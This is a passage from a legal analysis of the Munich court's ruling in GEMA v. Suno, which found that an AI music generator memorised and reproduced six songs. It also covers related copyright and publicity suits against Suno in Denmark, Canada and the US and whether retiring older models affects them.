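| "Forever Young" | Alphaville | 12 |
| "Rasputin" | Boney M. | 8 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus only) | Lou Bega | 4 |

Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the resemblance, because a full set of lyrics largely dictates the rhythm and the shape of the melody. The judges disagreed, because a composer can set the same words to completely different tunes, such as a slow ballad or a fast dance song. They also found that repeating the prompt did not steer the output, since each attempt started afresh with the same prompt and model. After listening to the songs and the outputs in court, they found all six originals recognisable.

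GEMA chose the best result out of as many as 176, which makes the model look more prone to copying than it was. But this selection doesn't account for the resemblance, because a model is very unlikely to match a long, distinctive melody by chance in that many attempts.

When the labels ran similar tests in 2024, Suno could answer that its model might have learned a tune from someone else's recording. That answer doesn't help Suno against GEMA, because copying any recording of a song also copies the composition.

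### Are the songs inside the model?

The court held that v3.5 and v4 contained copies of the six songs. It inferred this from the outputs, since Suno had trained on the songs and the model could reproduce them from prompts that did not specify the music. It also cited a 2025 study by Roh and colleagues, who gave Suno nonsense lyrics that imitated the sound and rhyme of real ones and found that it still tended to generate music close to the original.

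Suno replied that its weights were far too small to store even 1% of the training data. The judges considered this irrelevant, because GEMA claimed only that the model had memorised six songs. They also considered it irrelevant that nobody could identify which part of the weights held "Daddy Cool". They compared the weights to an MP3, which leaves out much of the original sound, and to a kind of JPEG image that scatters information throughout the file. In German law a copy is a physical fixation that people can perceive, if necessary with a machine, and Suno's own service was such a machine.

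Experts disagree about whether a model stores copies of the works it was trained on. Some think it stores only scattered information and assembles it afresh for each prompt, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI in November 2025, the English High Court also rejected the claim that an image model was an infringing copy, finding that "the model does not store any of those works" (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The two courts differ partly because the Munich judges had recognisable copies of all six songs as evidence. Neither court decided whether weights can be copies under US law.

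Suno also relied on an exception in EU law for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works to analyse them automatically. The court accepted that this exception can cover the preparation of training data, but it does not cover a song that stays in the finished model, because that copy serves no further analysis. The exception was also ruled out because of how Suno got round YouTube's rolling cipher.

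The judges held Suno, not the people who typed the prompts, responsible for the outputs because Suno had chosen the training data and designed the model, and GEMA's prompts had not determined the music. GEMA lost on one point, the right of making a work available to the public. That right covers only works people can get when they choose, and a user who may need 176 attempts cannot do so. The law firm CMS lists this right among those Suno infringed, but GEMA won under a broader right of communication to the public.

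### A German ruling on fair use

The German court applied German law to Suno's models and outputs in Germany, but US law to the copies Suno had made in the US for training. It therefore considered fair use, a defence that German copyright law does not have. The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* correctly reports that the court rejected this defence.

They could do this because a German statute lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer in the same court. Individual songwriters and publishers cannot use that rule. The judges researched the US law themselves, partly in the library of a Munich research institute, and refused Suno's request for an expert.

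The judges decided all four fair use factors against Suno, mainly because of the outputs. They wrote that training a music generator can be transformative, but that Suno's model had produced songs much like the six originals, which people could listen to for the same purpose. They distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the two Californian rulings on books, because the plaintiffs in those cases had no comparable outputs to show.

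The way Suno obtained the songs also counted against it. The judges treated the rolling cipher as an access control under section 1201(a) and saw circumventing it as bad faith.

On market harm, the court considered whether the outputs could replace the original songs. GEMA had not relied on a market for training licences, so the ruling does not help settle whether unpaid licence fees count as harm.

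Morrison Foerster describes the holding in GEMA v. Suno as applying when the model reproduces the songs in response to fairly simple prompts. Two other accounts describe it too broadly. The headline of law firm SKW Schwarz's summary, *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), suggests a ruling against AI training in general, and GEMA said the court had confirmed that AI companies need its licences under US law.

That limit makes the ruling less useful to Universal and Sony, who do not currently allege that Suno's outputs infringe their recordings. It could help US publishers more if they submit generated songs that contain their melodies. But an American judge is free to ignore a German court's reading of American law, and Suno can quote the passage where the court accepts that training can be transformative.

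### What the judgment requires

The court ordered Suno to stop using the six songs without GEMA's consent in four ways:

- copying them in the US to train a music model
- storing them in a model in Germany
- offering the public in Germany a model that contains them
- copying or communicating altered versions of them through outputs like those in the case

Each violation of these orders can bring a fine of up to €250,000. GEMA can enforce the orders before the judgment becomes final if it deposits €150,000 as security for each.

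Suno must also give GEMA information about its use of the songs and the revenue from it, and pay damages. These obligations cover only four of the songs, because one of the three writers of "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan" had not signed GEMA's agreement. The order on damages names only Suno's acts in Germany since 1 July 2023, though in its reasons the court also upheld a claim for the training in the US.

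DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026) noted that the court has not set the amount of damages. German law has no statutory damages, but GEMA can claim its own loss, a share of Suno's profits or the licence fee that reasonable parties would have agreed. For four songs, any of these would probably be small compared with the billions theoretically at stake in the labels' cases. The ruling matters more as a precedent for the rest of GEMA's repertoire.

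Suno could appeal the judgment, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*. No outlet appears to have reported an appeal by early December 2026, but Suno could have appealed without announcing it, so the judgment may not be final.

### Why retiring v3.5 and v4 does not end the German injunction

German courts presume that someone who has infringed a copyright will do so again. To remove that presumption, the infringer has to make a serious, unconditional and unlimited promise to stop, backed by a penalty. Suno made no such promise. After the hearing, it told the court that it no longer kept any weights on servers in Germany. The judges refused to consider this claim and added that it would not have been enough to remove the presumption.

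By the same reasoning, Suno's announcement in September that it had retired v3.5 and v4 does not lift the German part of the injunction. For the training in the US, the judges applied the American rule on voluntary cessation. They wrote that the disputed models were still running and that Suno had not shown the copying would never recur. If the case goes to appeal, Suno could now point out that it has retired those models, which would help it most with the American part of the injunction.

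The judges barred Suno from using the songs for training without GEMA's consent. Their injunction names v3.5 and v4, but German courts usually read such orders to cover essentially equivalent conduct, so GEMA could try to enforce it against v6 if v6 can also reproduce the songs. Alphaville originally released "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan" on a Warner label, but even if Warner gave Suno those recordings, Suno would still have needed permission for the songs. It is not public whether Warner supplied the recordings or whether anyone obtained permission for the songs.

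### The earlier ruling against OpenAI

The same chamber had ruled for GEMA against two OpenAI companies on 11 November 2025. Thyagarajan reports that the case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had memorised and reproduced in answer to simple prompts. As in the Suno case, the court held the developer, not the user, responsible for the outputs.

The main legal step was also the same. The headnotes of LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) describe memorisation in the model as a reproduction, which a court can establish by comparing the original with the output from a simple prompt. According to PwC's *LG München*, the judges ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex.

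The evidence was easier to assess in the OpenAI case, because a reader can compare two sets of lyrics word for word. In the Suno case, GEMA had supplied the lyrics itself, so they were not evidence about the model. The judges had to decide whether the music was still recognisable despite changes. They also had to consider the downloads from YouTube and the training in the US. GEMA describes the Suno decision as the first by a European court on AI training in the US.

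OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court. If the court rules that model weights do not contain copies, Suno could use that ruling against GEMA's claims over its models. The ruling would pose less risk to the findings on outputs and on training in the US, because the judges based them largely on what Suno's model generated and on the files Suno had copied. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) rightly warns that nothing is settled yet.

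### Koda and SOCAN

Koda, GEMA's Danish counterpart, sued Suno in Denmark in November 2025, also to protect the rights of songwriters and publishers. The complaint predates v6, so it was not a response to Suno's new data or licences.

Danish courts do not have to follow the Munich judgment, but they apply national laws based on the same EU directives on copying and on text and data mining. Koda can therefore use much of the German reasoning about models and outputs. A claim over training in the US is harder, because the Munich court heard that claim under a special rule in German law. Unless Koda finds a comparable basis in Danish law, it will do better to focus on what Suno offers people in Denmark.

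SOCAN represents songwriters and publishers in Canada, and its claim against Suno also concerns compositions. Canada has fair dealing instead of fair use. Suno would have to show that it copied for a purpose listed in the statute, such as research, private study or criticism, before a judge considered whether the copying was fair. The Supreme Court of Canada has interpreted "research" broadly. In 2012 it ruled against SOCAN, holding that people who listened to short previews in online music shops were researching what to buy. Suno would still need a much broader interpretation to cover training a commercial music generator on whole songs.

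SOCAN must also address where the copying happened. Canadian courts can apply Canadian law to a foreign internet service that has a real and substantial connection to Canada. Songs that Suno delivers to Canadian users fit that test better than files it copied on American servers. Replacing the old models could therefore affect SOCAN's case more than it would affect a claim limited to training, because Suno no longer uses those models to deliver new songs to Canadians.

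### Publishers and other song owners in the US

Reservoir's suit of 21 October 2026, which covers 1,050 compositions, is typical of publishers' claims. Statutory damages range from an ordinary minimum of $787,500 to a theoretical maximum of $157.5 million. Reservoir sued six weeks after Suno released v6, but it can still challenge any copies Suno had already made of those songs.

Round Hill, a company that owns and manages music rights, is suing Bright Data as well as Suno. Suno's leaked code used Bright Data's proxies to download audio from YouTube. To win against both companies, Round Hill has to show that Suno copied its songs and also why Bright Data, as a supplier, should be liable.

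That may be difficult after the Supreme Court's March ruling for Cox on liability for customers' infringement. Bright Data can argue that it, too, sold a general service that people also use lawfully. Round Hill would have a stronger answer if it could show that Bright Data encouraged the downloads or designed its service for them. Suno's switch to v6 does not affect this dispute, since any help from Bright Data came before the earlier models were trained.

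In November 2026, holders of rights in songs by Elvis Presley and Eminem also sued. Their suits partly overlap with the labels' interests, because Sony controls most of Presley's famous recordings and Universal controls most of Eminem's. When different companies own the recording and the song, each can probably seek its own award for the same download.

Song owners who waited until November to sue may have trouble meeting the three-year time limit if a court counts from the copying rather than from its discovery. The dates Suno gave in Munich suggest that it did some of its downloading before November 2023 and some afterwards.

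Owners of compositions can bring a claim over v6 more directly than Universal and Sony can. They could show that Warner gave Suno a cover of their song without clearing the composition, or that v6 generates their melody. They would not have to prove that sounds from an old recording survived in the new model. Covers almost certainly raise this problem for Presley's repertoire, because so many artists have recorded those songs. Fewer artists have covered Eminem's songs, though a remix or a recording with a sample can raise the same problem.

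If Suno did train v6 on such a recording, it could owe damages for v6 in addition to those for its earlier models. Suno could reduce the risk by asking Warner who controls the composition behind each recording and leaving out any whose composition isn't licensed.

### Independent artists

Tony Justice's proposed class action differs from the labels' and publishers' cases because many independent artists own both their songs and their recordings. They can sue Suno for copying either, and for outputs that repeat their melodies. Judge Saylor ruled before Suno released v6 that their claim over outputs could continue, so his ruling covers only the earlier models.

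A class action makes sense for artists who could not afford to sue alone, but the judge would have to approve the class, which requires its members' claims to have enough in common. Suno can argue that each artist's ownership, registration and evidence of copying raise separate questions. The artists can answer that Suno collected their music in the same way and that software can match large numbers of files at once, as it did for the labels.

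Suno has not specifically ruled out that v6's training data includes music by independent artists without a deal. Those artists therefore have a reason to ask for v6's training files and for an injunction that is not limited to retired models.

### The Isbell class action over names and likenesses

The Isbell class action concerns the use of artists' names and likenesses, not copyright. US states protect these through what is usually called the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. Some states extend it to voices. The right belongs to the artist, even if a label owns the recording and a publisher owns the song.

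To win their state claim, the artists would have to show that Suno used their identities, which is different from showing that it copied their music. Neither a fair use ruling nor a licence for recordings would therefore necessarily settle the claim. Suno's likely defences include free speech and the argument that federal copyright law overrides the state claim.

Replacing the training data does not by itself change how Suno treats artists' names. Suno's name filter missed some in the labels' 2024 tests. Whether the switch to v6 helps depends on whether the new service still uses artists' identities commercially without their consent. Warner, at least, has promised its artists an opt-in.

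### What replacing the earlier models affects

Replacing the models does not cancel damages for past conduct in any of these cases. Where damages grow with continued use, it can stop them from growing further. Its effect on an injunction depends on the law and on what v6 does:

| Claim | What the replacement affects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GEMA, Germany | Neither, for now | The injunction stands, and Suno has given no penalty-backed promise to stop |
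| Koda, Denmark | Possibly a future injunction | Suno can say it has stopped, but v6 may still use Danish songs |
| SOCAN, Canada | Possibly a future injunction | The old models no longer generate songs for Canadian users |
| Reservoir and Round Hill against Suno | Possibly a future injunction | Licensed recordings may still contain their compositions |
| Round Hill against Bright Data | Neither | The claim concerns Bright Data's own part in the downloads |
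| Owners of Presley and Eminem songs | Possibly a future injunction | Suno can cite the retirement, but covers and matching melodies could keep the dispute alive |
| Justice and other independent artists | Possibly a future injunction | Suno has not specifically ruled out their music in v6 |
| Isbell, names and likenesses | Neither, unless Suno also changed how it uses artists' identities | New training data alone does not settle the claim |
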